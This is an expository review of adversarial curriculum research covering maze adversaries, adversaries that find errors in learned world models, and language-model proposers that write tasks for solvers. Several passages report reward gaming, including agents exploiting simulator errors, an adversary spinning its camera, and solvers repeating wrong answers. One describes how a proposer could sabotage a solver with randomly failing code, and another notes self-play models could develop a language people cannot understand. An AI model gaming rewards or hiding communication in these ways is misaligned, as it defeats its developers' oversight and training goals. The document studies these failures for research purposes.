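On 12 test mazes, a model trained with this score succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 54% for the method it built on, after the same number of updates. Cho and colleagues also compared the score with Sampling for Learnability in a version of the robot task with several robots. The two methods performed about equally well, but the new score did not require extra attempts to measure success rates. That comparison used three runs per method and about a fifth of the original amount of training.

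In a separate set of runs, raising the weight on prediction error, α, from 1 to 100 lowered the average success rate from 70% to 7%. At α = 100, the score is almost entirely prediction error, much like the reward in Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme. One likely reason for the drop is that the model sees only a small part of the maze at a time, so the next observation often contains walls it could not have predicted. Error from those walls does not show that the maze would be useful for training. Cho and colleagues warn that prediction error becomes noisy when the environment is random.

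The contribution of each part is less clear. In one set of runs, removing prediction error cut success from 70% to 40%, while removing co-learnability cut it only to 65%. In another set, apparently with the same settings, success was 60% without prediction error and 50% without co-learnability, which reverses their order of importance.

The theoretical argument for the new score also has a gap. Cho and colleagues show that mistakes about what actions lead to can change the regret estimate by at most a fixed multiple of the prediction error. They add that multiple to the score and conclude that the estimate must improve. This would follow only if the change were always as large as possible and in the same direction. If the mistakes have no effect on regret, the extra term makes the estimate worse.

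### When an overestimate makes an impossible maze look useful

Positive value loss scores easy mazes too highly when the predicted outcome is too low. The estimate by Mead and colleagues instead counts outcomes that are worse than predicted, so it scores impossible mazes too highly when the prediction is too high.

A maze's exit may be visible behind a wall but impossible to reach. In most earlier mazes a visible exit was reachable, so the value function might predict a 0.9 chance of success when the exit comes into view. When the target model then fails, the estimated regret would be 0.9, although the true regret is zero. An adversary trained on this score could earn a high reward by building mazes with exits that look reachable but aren't. The rule that never-solved mazes score zero blocks this strategy, but it doesn't correct overestimates in mazes that the target model has solved at least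 once.

Mead and colleagues tested several scores on three kinds of task: ordinary mazes, mazes where the model must fetch a key to open a locked door, and puzzles where the model pushes boxes into storage places. The first three rows below use the same replay method and differ only in the score.

| How the method chose tasks | Mazes solved | Key mazes solved | Box puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
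| Positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Best-return estimate | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Estimate by Mead and colleagues | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| At random | 76% | 52% | 0% |

In the key mazes, positive value loss was far worse than no score at all. Few random mazes make the key necessary, and a score that favours easy mazes rarely selects them. The new estimate did find them, but it had no such advantage in the box puzzles. When the method also mutated stored tasks, agents trained with the best-return estimate solved 51% of the puzzles, while those trained with the new one solved only 21%. Mead and colleagues suggest that the supply of tasks explains the difference. Most random box puzzles are impossible and score zero under either estimate, and many of the rest are already hard, so favouring hard tasks helps less. Learnability did well in both kinds of maze but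 almost completely failed on the puzzles, so success in mazes is poor evidence that a score will work elsewhere.

### What destabilised a trained adversary

A replay method can choose only among the tasks that a generator produces. PAIRED instead trains an adversary to build tasks and rewards it with the gap between two solvers' results. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) investigates why PAIRED often performs worse than its theory suggests. The adversary has to set more than 169 parameters to build a maze and then receives a single reward, which doesn't identify the choices that mattered. Both solvers also keep changing, so the same maze can earn a different reward later.

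Two characteristic failures appeared in these experiments. In the maze task, the adversary's policy became almost deterministic too early. It built mazes with fewer and fewer walls, and the target model did badly on the harder test mazes. A similar loss of diversity occurs in language models that set tasks for each other.

In a car-racing task, the target model fell behind the antagonist early in training and never caught up. After five million steps, it still couldn't drive round simple circular tracks that the antagonist handled easily. The adversary kept building simple tracks because they still produced high regret, meaning a large gap in performance between the two. This gap was real, and the antagonist had shown that the tracks were learnable by training on them with the same algorithm, but the target model did not improve as PAIRED's theory predicts.

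Mediratta and colleagues tried a separate remedy for each failure. They added an entropy bonus that rewarded the adversary and both solvers for varying their choices. They also trained the target model to copy the antagonist by penalizing the KL divergence between their policies. They tested both remedies on 12 mazes after training on mazes with 25 walls.

| Version | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 24% |
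| With imitation | 18% |
| With an entropy bonus | 45% |
| With both | 59% |
| Replay of high-scoring random mazes | 64% |

The entropy bonus was more dependable than imitation. When the number of walls could vary from 0 to 60, the bonus worked best without imitation. In car racing, the best version combined the bonus with imitation in both directions, and it beat the replay method. The standard code for PAIRED had set the bonus to zero in the maze experiments, so some of PAIRED's poor results in earlier comparisons may be due to that setting rather than a flaw in the regret reward.

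Even with the entropy bonus, PAIRED depends on its antagonist. Mead and colleagues found that PAIRED's target model performed extremely poorly in the key mazes. They attribute this to the antagonist, which had trained on the same mazes and was no more likely than the target to have learned to use the key, so the adversary would have gained little reward by building mazes that required it.

### Building the maze during the attempt

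Mead and colleagues made the adversary's reward more informative by letting it build the maze while the target model explores. The adversary fills in only the squares that are about to come into view, and each part of the reward goes to the choices it made just before. With the same regret estimate, the target model solved 34% of the ordinary test mazes when trained with an adversary that built the whole maze in advance, and 96% when the adversary built it during the attempt.

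An entropy bonus on the contents of each square would have encouraged the adversary to place exits, keys and doors as often as walls. The researchers replaced that part of the bonus with a KL penalty towards a reference policy that gives exits, keys and doors a 1% probability each.

When the researchers trained this adversary on positive value loss or the best-return estimate, the target model did no better than one trained on random mazes, and usually did worse. In ordinary mazes, the best-return estimate had ranked random tasks reasonably well. Using it as the adversary's reward is a harder test, because training pushes the adversary towards mazes the estimate overrates, including kinds that random generation would seldom produce.

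The best method depended on the size of the maze. On 17 × 17 key mazes, target models solved 78% of the tests with the trained adversary and 77% with the replay method. On 21 × 21 mazes, the figures were 80% and 43%, and replay with mutation reached only 31%. With all three methods, target models solved at least 84% after training on 13 × 13 mazes, although they also trained for twice as many updates. Random generation rarely produces large mazes that require the key, so replay has few good tasks to choose from.

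Training the adversary took about four times as long as using the replay methods. It also required knowing exactly which squares the target model was about to see, which is simple on a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game or with a physical robot. Mead and colleagues suggest using a learned simulator instead, so the adversary could generate the target model's observations directly.

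## Experiments with adversaries of learned simulators

A learned simulator, or world model, predicts what will follow an agent's actions. Developers train agents in these simulators because it is faster and safer than training in the real environment. An agent trained on the reward the simulator predicts learns to exploit the simulator's errors. If the agent is instead rewarded for the difference between the simulator's predictions and what happens in the real environment, it exposes those errors.

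Let J_real(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns in reality, and J_sim(π) the total that the simulator predicts for it. Then

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + [J_sim(π) − J_real(π)].

Training inside the simulator raises the left-hand side, either because the agent gets better at the task or because it finds situations in which the simulator is too optimistic. The agent's reward does not distinguish between the two. An adversary rewarded only for the size of the term in brackets has no incentive to be good at the task, but someone has to run it in the real environment to calculate its reward.

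*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets up a zero-sum game in which one player looks for the policy whose real and predicted values differ most. The adversaries described below instead earn reward for errors in the predicted observations, including errors that don't affect the task.

### Agents that exploit the simulator

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a video game in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a simulator on the recordings, and then trained an agent entirely inside it. In early runs, the agent found two tricks that don't work in the real game. It could move in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing, and if a fireball did start to form, it could move so that the fireball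 vanished.

Their remedy was to make the simulator more random by raising a setting called the temperature.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

The agent with the highest score in the simulator did slightly worse in the real game than random play. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had not needed to search for a trick. The researchers could not identify the best temperature, 1.15, from the simulated scores and had to test the agents in the real game.

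For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber also suggested the opposite reward, in which the agent acts in the real environment and its reward is the simulator's training loss. The agent would then seek out unfamiliar situations, and the data it collected could improve the simulator. This is close to Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme, and they did not test it in the paper.

More recent simulators have the same weakness. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined simulators of a four-legged walking robot that had been rebuilt from 10,000 rows of recorded data containing no falls. The simulators were accurate on recordings held back from training. For walking policies trained inside them, the simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics engine. These policies had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further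 from the training data than those of the original developers' policy.

The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls a policy's exploitation of a simulator's errors the most stringent test of the simulator's reliability. A policy trained inside the simulator can therefore serve as an adversary, even though it isn't rewarded for finding errors. But it finds only errors that increase its reward, and they remain hidden until someone runs the policy in the real world.

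Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, repaired a simulator using data from the policy that was exploiting it. They trained robot-arm policies inside a video simulator, and the simulated success rate kept rising while the success rate in the actual test environment lagged behind. They then retrained the simulator on 1,000 attempts by the improved policy. After further training, the policy succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on two sets of tasks. When the 1,000 extra attempts came from the original policy instead, it succeeded in 77.5%, hardly better than the 75.8% without extra data. The improved policy's attempts were more useful because they covered the situations it had learned to reach.

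*HaWMPO* (2026) penalises a robot policy for actions on which the simulator's predictions go badly wrong, whereas an adversary would earn reward for those actions.

### Why an imperfect simulator is almost always exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, gives exploitation a formal definition. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

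J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π).

An agent that used the simulator to choose between them would then pick the worse one. The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that includes every small variation on some policy. Under these conditions, a simulator avoids being exploitable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or if either the simulator or reality gives every policy the same value. The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies close to the best.

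The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value in reality and lowers it in the simulator, small steps in that direction and in the opposite direction give the two policies in the definition. If no such change exists anywhere, the two values always rise and fall together, and the proof shows that the rankings must then be identical.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. If two rankings differ, some pair of policies is either reversed or tied in only one of them. A reversed pair already meets the definition, so the theorem adds only that the differences cannot all be ties. It doesn't show that the reversal is large or that training would find it.

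A second theorem limits how large the reversals can be. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, and let δ be the simulator's largest error for any state and action, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state. Reality and the simulator cannot prefer opposite policies by more than ε each, provided that the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

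H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)],

where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps, because errors compound.

In practice, δ is hard to know because it is the worst error over all situations, not the average over recorded ones. The walking robot's simulators did well on held-out recordings but still failed to predict falls. An adversary that searches for large errors can show that δ is at least a certain size, but failing to find any would not prove that δ is small.

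### PROWL: an adversary that plays Minecraft

In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues built an adversary that acts in the real environment and earns reward for the simulator's errors. The real environment was Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building in a world made of blocks. The simulator was a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, first trained on recordings of people looking for caves. The adversary started as a copy of VPT, an agent that had already learned to play from online videos.

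Training then repeated these steps:

1. The adversary played an episode of Minecraft.
2. The simulator received the opening frames and the adversary's actions, and predicted the frames that followed.
3. A program compared the prediction with the real frames, scored the episode, and stored it in a buffer of up to 256 episodes. When the buffer was full, the lowest-scoring episode dropped out.
4. After every 16 episodes, the adversary's policy was updated to earn more reward.
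5. After every 24 episodes, the simulator trained on a mixture of half buffer episodes and half human recordings. The program then rescored the whole buffer.

The adversary searched for errors in a simulator that stayed fixed for 24 episodes at a time. The human recordings were meant to stop the simulator from forgetting ordinary play. In this phase, only the simulator's parameters that process actions, about 280 million, could change.

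The score had three terms:

score = z(latent error) + λ · z(motion error) + change in latent error.

The *latent error* is the difference between the predicted and real frames after a separate network has compressed them. The *motion error* compares how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves between frames. The function z gives the number of standard deviations by which each error exceeds the buffer's average, and λ is the weight on the motion error.

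The motion term detects errors that comparisons of appearance miss. If the player turns and the simulated view freezes, each predicted frame can still look like plausible Minecraft. In one episode with a fast turn, the original simulator's motion error exceeded 60 pixels per frame, while that of a simulator trained with the adversary was 20 to 30. The two simulators scored nearly the same on three measures of appearance.

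The third term is the change in an episode's latent error since the previous scoring. It is negative when the simulator has improved, so episodes it has learned lose priority. A reward for learning progress has the opposite sign, since it is positive when the error falls. An episode that the simulator cannot learn, perhaps because of irreducible noise, keeps its high error and is likely to stay in the buffer.

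The paper is inconsistent about the adversary's reward. In the main text, the reward is the full score, but in the appendix it is latent error alone. If the appendix is correct, the other two terms affected only which episodes the simulator trained on.

A KL penalty kept the adversary close to the original VPT agent, so that the failures it found might also occur in ordinary play. Some safety tests include a likelihood term for a similar reason.

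### The KL weight and the spinning camera

Güzel and colleagues varied the weights on the KL penalty and on motion. In total, the adversaries found 27 new combinations of actions, such as turning quickly while sprinting forwards and sidestepping. A combination counted as new only if it appeared neither in the human data nor in episodes that the unmodified VPT agent had generated.

| KL weight | Motion weight λ | What the adversary did |
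|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Spun the camera; found none of the 27 new combinations |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | Explored broadly; found the most episodes with new combinations |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | Found a narrower set of failures; training on them also helped with failures that other adversaries had found |

With a weight of 0.5, the adversary moved the camera about twice as fast as the adversaries with stronger penalties. It was gaming the reward, since fast turns produce large errors, probably in part because they bring into view scenery that the simulator has not been shown and cannot predict reliably. Güzel and colleagues describe the spins as technically learnable, but say they used up capacity the simulator needed for more useful situations. The average error in this adversary's buffer stayed high throughout training.

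The idealised formula for a KL penalty may explain why halving the weight made such a difference. Before rescaling, the formula multiplies the probability of a behaviour that earns a reward of 3 by about 7 at a weight of 1.5, 20 at 1.0, and 400 at 0.5. A trick that the reference agent almost never uses can therefore dominate the trained agent's behaviour once the penalty is slightly too weak.

Fast turning can expose a real weakness in the simulator rather than game the reward. In *Introducing PROWL-1*, Hawke (2026) of Odyssey, the company where much of the team worked, describes a manoeuvre discovered by the adversary in which the player pivots 180 degrees and dashes away. The manoeuvre does not occur in the human recordings, and the original simulator's picture collapsed halfway through the turn. After training, the simulator rendered it correctly. The difference between this discovery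 and the spinning depends on whether training on the failure makes the simulator better at predicting other things, not on the size of the error or the speed of the camera.

### Gains over a baseline with equal compute

A simulator that trains for longer on more Minecraft episodes will probably improve even if nobody chooses the episodes cleverly. Güzel and colleagues therefore trained a second simulator in the same way, with the same number of updates and the same share of human recordings, but let the unmodified VPT agent play the episodes. Any difference between the two simulators should then come from the adversary's choice of actions. (The compute is equal only for the simulator, since training the adversary takes extra.)

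In the table, lower numbers are better. The first three rows use the simulator trained with a KL weight of 1.0, and the last three use the one trained with 1.5.

| Test | Original simulator | Equal-compute baseline | With the adversary | Reduction from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three new tasks, latent error | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 | 2.5% |
| Three new tasks, motion error | 28.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 3.9% |
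| Hardest tenth of those clips, motion error | 37.1 | 31.6 | 29.4 | 6.9% |
| Failures found by other adversaries, latent error | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.685 | 5.8% |
| Looking for caves, latent error | 0.557 | 0.544 | 0.526 | 3.5% |
| Frame 200 of a long prediction, perceptual error | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.695 | 6.7% |

Motion error on the new tasks fell by 13% with the adversary, but the baseline, which used ordinary extra training, achieved more than two-thirds of that reduction. The long predictions are the clearest evidence for the adversary, because the baseline did no better on them than the original simulator. On the 27 new action combinations, the simulator trained with a weight of 1.0 had 4.5% less latent error and 9.1% less motion error than the baseline. That test favours the adversarially trained simulator, because combinations counted as new only if they were absent from the baseline's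 episodes.

The paper reports that the gains grow on harder clips. This is true of motion error, but the advantage over the baseline in latent error fell from 2.5% on all clips to 1.6% on the hardest tenth.

Güzel and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the variation between runs is unknown, and a difference of 2 or 3% could be partly luck. The comparison between KL weights is weaker still, because the two highlighted runs also differed in their motion weight and each was tested mainly on the tasks where the researchers expected it to do well. The results do not establish that a weight of 1.0 is better for new tasks or that 1.5 is better for long predictions. The failure at 0.5 was much larger and showed up in several measurements, though it too comes from one run.

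### Reading a reward that keeps changing

Reinforcement learning researchers usually judge progress by the return, the total reward per episode. In PROWL, the simulator learns along with the adversary, so a falling return could mean that the simulator improved or that the adversary got worse, and the return could stay steady while both improve rapidly.

Rewarding the adversary with the full score caused a second problem, because the score is relative to the buffer. Suppose an episode has a latent error of 0.8. If the buffer's average is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.1, the first term of the score is 2. Once the adversary has filled the buffer with episodes that average 0.8, that term is 0 for an identical episode, even if the simulator has not changed.

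Güzel and colleagues used the return only as a sanity check and relied on other measurements:

- **Divergence from the original agent.** The KL divergence showed how far the adversary had moved from ordinary play, and it separated the run with a weight of 0.5 from the others.
- **Camera speed.** This served as a tripwire for spinning. It would not have detected a different trick, such as repeatedly opening and closing a menu.
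- **Average error in the buffer.** In successful runs, it first rose as the adversary found harder cases and then fell as the simulator learned them. With a weight of 0.5, it stayed high.
- **Tests on other episodes.** Clips of human play and failures found by other adversaries gave each simulator a test that its own adversary could not influence.

By saving old versions of the adversary and the simulator, researchers could tell whether a change in the adversary's return came from the adversary or the simulator. Suppose the return falls from 0.8 to 0.5 during training. If the final adversary earns 0.9 against the first simulator, both have improved, but the simulator has improved more. If it earns only 0.4, the adversary has got worse.

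### Changing the environment instead of acting in it

An adversary can also expose a simulator's errors by building the environment and leaving the actions to someone else. Li and Leonetti (2026), in *Adversarial Curriculum Generation for World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Model-driven Adversarial Curriculum. The adversary receives an 8 × 8 grid that contains only walls and empty squares, and may change up to half of the squares by adding objects such as keys, doors and lava. An agent then moves around the grid at random while the simulator predicts the result of each move. The adversary's reward is

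λ₁ × prediction error + λ₂ × validity + λ₃ × diversity,

or a fixed penalty if the grid has no solution. A search program checks for a route to the goal, and the validity term gives a larger bonus for longer routes. The diversity term rewards grids that differ from earlier ones.

A simulator can learn what happens when someone walks into a wall even from an unsolvable maze, which is useless to an agent learning to solve mazes. Li and Leonetti still exclude such mazes, because an agent shut in one corner never encounters the objects elsewhere. The limit on edits partly serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in PROWL, and because the agent moves at random, the adversary cannot raise the error through a trick like spinning the camera. The adversary could still place the same confusing arrangement in every grid, so the diversity term discourages repetition. Without that term, the adversary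 kept returning to similar patterns, and the simulator's predictions were worse and less stable.

Li and Leonetti tested the simulators on 15 larger and more complex layouts that did not appear in training, and averaged the results over five runs. The simulator trained with the adversary improved much faster than one trained on randomly edited grids, although the latter reached a similar error with more data. A simulator trained directly on the 15 layouts learned most slowly, because an agent moving at random rarely reached the important objects in them. Giving the adversary information about where the simulator had previously gone wrong helped only slightly.

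They also say that their method distinguishes learnable structure from noise. The experiments can't support this, because nothing in their grids was random. In a random environment, the error term would reward the agent for finding noise, as any other reward for prediction error would.

A search over starting conditions may be enough to find the weaknesses of a simulator that is no longer learning. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched among 12,016 valid starting positions for a task in which an agent pushes a block to a target. Each position's score was the average of the worst four prediction errors in eight runs, minus a penalty if too little happened. With 64 positions to try, their method found an error above a set threshold in 55% of searches, compared with 41% for a standard search algorithm and 11% for random choice. On Atari games, where they searched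 over sequences of similar actions, random choice or a standard algorithm did best.

Because the highest scores could partly reflect luck, Shi and colleagues repeated the tests with new random seeds after each search. The selected positions had an average error of 1.31, compared with 1.19 for the default starting position, so the failures were repeatable but only moderately worse than normal. In a separate experiment, positions next to the worst ones had an average error of 1.25, compared with 0.55 around randomly chosen positions, which suggests that the search had found regions of failure rather than isolated points.

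*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses the simulator's gradients, rather than a search in the environment, to find the small changes to recorded states and actions that most increase the prediction error. It then trains the simulator on the altered data, which made planning with the simulator more stable. But because the changes are small, the altered data stays close to the recordings, so the method would be unlikely to discover a manoeuvre like the pivot and dash.

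## Experiments in which language models set tasks for each other

Developers train language models to reason by rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a program can check. Any fixed collection of problems becomes too easy as the model improves, so training needs a steady supply of new ones at the right level. Several research groups have therefore trained an adversary, the *proposer*, to write tasks for the target model, the *solver*. Both are language models. The solver attempts each task several times, and the share of attempts that succeed is the solve rate, s. Training updates both models, and the proposer then writes tasks for the improved solver.

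A proposer that writes text or code has much more freedom than one that places walls in a maze. It can ask a question with no definite answer, copy an old task, or write code that makes the solver fail at random. Most of these systems therefore combine a reward for difficulty with a validity check.

### Two rewards for difficulty

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model is both the proposer and the solver of tasks about short Python programs. Suppose a program adds up the squares of a list of numbers, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 14. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 14, or write the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The proposer doesn't have to work out the answer to its own task, because running the program produces it.

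The validity check rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. Two runs catch only some programs with random outputs. For example, a program that gives a different answer one time in ten still passes 82% of the time.

The proposer's reward for a valid task is

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s otherwise.

If a perfect solver would always succeed, 1 − s is the solver's regret. The exception at s = 0 removes the reward for tasks the solver never gets right and so can't yet learn from.

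After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 46.8% on tests of coding and mathematics, up from 39.8%. When the researchers trained only the solver, it reached 45.4%, so the proposer's reward accounted for just 1.4 of the 7 points. (The two roles share parameters, so the proposer still changed as the solver learned.) The proposer was normally shown some of its past tasks and asked to write something different. Removing those examples had a larger effect than removing its reward, lowering the average to 43.8%.

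Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained two separate models on mathematics questions, with no program to supply the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer serves as the correct one. If p̂ is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the proposer earns

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|.

R-Zero's reward peaks when half the attempts agree, much as learnability peaks at a success rate of one half. If the number of successful attempts rises from one in ten to five in ten, Absolute Zero's reward falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while R-Zero's formula, applied to the same success rates, rises from 0.2 to 1.

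However, the solver's majority answer can be wrong. If the correct answer is 41 and the solver answers 42 five times and 41 three times, the proposer still earns the full reward, and the solver then trains to answer 42. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, 79% of majority answers were correct in the first round of training, and the share fell as the questions became harder.

Huang and colleagues added two safeguards. They grouped similar questions and subtracted each group's share of the batch from its members' rewards, so if a quarter of the questions were near-copies of each other, each lost 0.25. They also trained the solver only on questions where three to seven of the ten attempts agreed, partly because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous. Without the repetition penalty, a 4-billion-parameter solver's average mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 45.8%.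 Without the filter, its average general reasoning score fell from 31.2% to 26.7%.

The benefit of training the proposer varied between solvers. With questions from an untrained proposer, the 4-billion-parameter solver gained 2.4 points in mathematics, and training the proposer added another 4.9. For an 8-billion-parameter solver, the figures were 3.5 and 1.6. Every model tested declined after several rounds, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round.

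*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for disagreement among several solvers. As with the ensembles of world models, this reward would not reveal a mistake that all the solvers make.

### Injecting and repairing bugs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to real software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. A single model with 32 billion parameters acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer receives a software project, works out how to run its tests, and breaks the code, which the solver then has to repair.

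The proposer submits five files:

- a patch that introduces the bug
- a patch that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it
- a script that runs the tests
- a program that reads the test results
- a list of the test files needed to judge a repair.

Weakening the tests imitates a common situation in real software, where a bug survives because no test covers it. The solver sees the broken project and a reversed version of the test changes, which shows how the code should behave. Before grading a repair, the system restores the original test files, so the solver can't pass by editing them. It also deletes the project's version history so the solver can't look up the original code.

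A bug must pass several validity checks. The tests must pass on the original code, and a minimum number must fail once the bug is in place. Some of those failures must disappear when the tests are weakened. The bug must also change a minimum number of files, and each changed file must contribute to the test failures. To check this, the system restores one file at a time and requires at least one failing test to pass again.

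The proposer's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails a validity check
- −α if it is valid but s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise.

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8, so a valid bug that nobody can fix earns −0.8, while an invalid one earns −1. This difference gives the proposer an incentive to learn to write valid bugs even before it can judge their difficulty. But if every bug in a batch is valid and unsolved, all of them earn −0.8 and the reward doesn't distinguish between them, which is the same disengagement that stalled the evolving populations.

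The solver earns 1 for a repair that passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. Some of its failed repairs become new tasks, in which it must fix both the original bug and its own mistakes. The researchers stopped after one such round, because further rounds were more likely to repeat existing bugs.

Self-play training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model did better than the same model trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the improvement did not come only from familiarity with the format.

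When simply asked for bugs, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It produced more useful tasks when told to remove substantial pieces of code, and the best results came from mixing these tasks with bugs made by undoing past changes to the project.

The difficulty reward, by contrast, made little difference. In one experiment, the proposer instead earned 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, and the solver did almost as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that the solve rate is too noisy a signal, and that tasks of the wrong difficulty waste effort but do no harm. Continuing to write new bugs did help, since a solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs did worse.

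### The solve rate that earns the most

The proposer does best with bugs somewhat easier than the hardest solvable ones, even though the reward for a valid bug seems to encourage the lowest solve rate above zero. This is because the system estimates the solve rate from a limited number of attempts, and a very hard bug will often have no successes.

Suppose that each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p. The average measured solve rate is then p. If the formula 1 − (1 + α)s applied everywhere, the average reward would be 1 − (1 + α)p. The formula already gives the correct reward of −α at s = 1. At s = 0 it would give 1, but the actual reward is −α, which is lower by 1 + α. This happens with probability (1 − p)^G, so the expected reward is

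1 − (1 + α)[p + (1 − p)^G].

The proposer earns the most when the expression in square brackets is smallest. Setting its derivative to zero gives

1 − G(1 − p)^(G − 1) = 0,

and therefore

p = 1 − G^(−1/(G − 1)).

With the eight attempts that Wei and colleagues used, the expected reward is highest at a solve rate of about 0.26. They put the best rate at around 0.2, which gives nearly the same reward. With 64 attempts, the best rate is about 0.06. The table shows the expected reward for α = 0.8.

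| True solve rate, p | Expected reward, 8 attempts | Expected reward, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.68 | 0.04 |
| 0.06 | −0.21 | 0.86 |
| 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

So if a developer uses more attempts for a more accurate measurement, the proposer also aims for much harder tasks. Changing α doesn't move the target, because α only rescales the expression in brackets. It does change how the reward for a useless bug compares with the reward for an invalid one.

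The expected reward for a valid task in Absolute Zero is 1 − p − (1 − p)^G, which peaks at the same solve rate. Rewards symmetrical around one half behave differently. For example, the average measured learnability is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G), which peaks at p = 0.5 for any number of attempts.

The same calculation helps explain why the difficulty reward made so little difference. For a bug with the best solve rate, the reward from eight attempts averages 0.37, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. A bug with a solve rate of 0.4 earns only 0.12 less on average, so a single measurement is weak evidence of which bug was better. The proposer also has to work out what made it better.

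### How a proposer could stop the solver from learning

A proposer may set useless tasks even when it reaches the solve rate that earns it the most reward. Wei and colleagues describe two theoretical strategies that would earn the highest expected reward indefinitely while the solver learned nothing.

One strategy for the proposer is to make the program fail at random. It could add a function that raises an error 74% of the time, then scramble the rest of the code so that the solver can't find the function. Any repair would then succeed 26% of the time, however good the solver was at ordinary debugging. This is the coin-toss problem again, but here the proposer creates the randomness.

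Requiring the tests to give the same result every time would not prevent this, because the proposer could make the outcome depend on a number calculated from the text of the code. The same repair would then always get the same result, but whether a new repair passed would still be effectively random. The proposer could also add an exception so that the original code always passes.

The other strategy is to adjust a single difficulty setting indefinitely. If the solver can multiply five-digit numbers, the proposer sets problems with six digits, then seven. It could also chain easy tasks together and require the solver to complete them all. A solver that succeeds at each task 80% of the time completes a chain of six about 26% of the time. If it improves to 90%, the proposer needs a chain of 13 to keep the completion rate about the same. The tasks would be valid and the difficulty well chosen,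 but the solver would practise only one skill.

Because of these strategies, Wei and colleagues recommend that proposers not optimise their reward fully. They suggest basing tasks on a large and varied collection of real code or documents, and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, for example with a KL penalty towards the original model. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human writing, because two copies of a model could develop an efficient way of communicating that people don't understand.

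### Training with and without a validity check

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of what validity checks contribute. It used a 4-billion-parameter model in both roles, and the tasks were to predict the output of Python programs. The validity check admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the check, any proposal in the right format could become a training task.

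The experiments also varied the rewards. The solver earned reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver succeeded less often. Success meant matching either the real output or the output the proposer claimed.

As a control, they repeated the experiment in a small invented language with 15 operations, where every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its answer. The table gives the final accuracy for the seven combinations they tested.

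| Validity check | Answer used in the proposer's reward | Answer used in the solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, deterministic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Yes | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Yes | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| No | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| No | Proposer's claim | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
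| No | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| No | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | *0.14* | *0.53* |

In Python, every run with the check learned, while every run without it ended far below its starting accuracy. Pu and colleagues identify two causes of these failures. First, a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, these solvers' answers were almost perfectly consistent and almost never right. Second, a solver rewarded for matching the program's real output could not do this, but its proposer filled the training data with programs whose output was ambiguous. For example, Python may print the items of a set in a different order each time it starts, so a solver could reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

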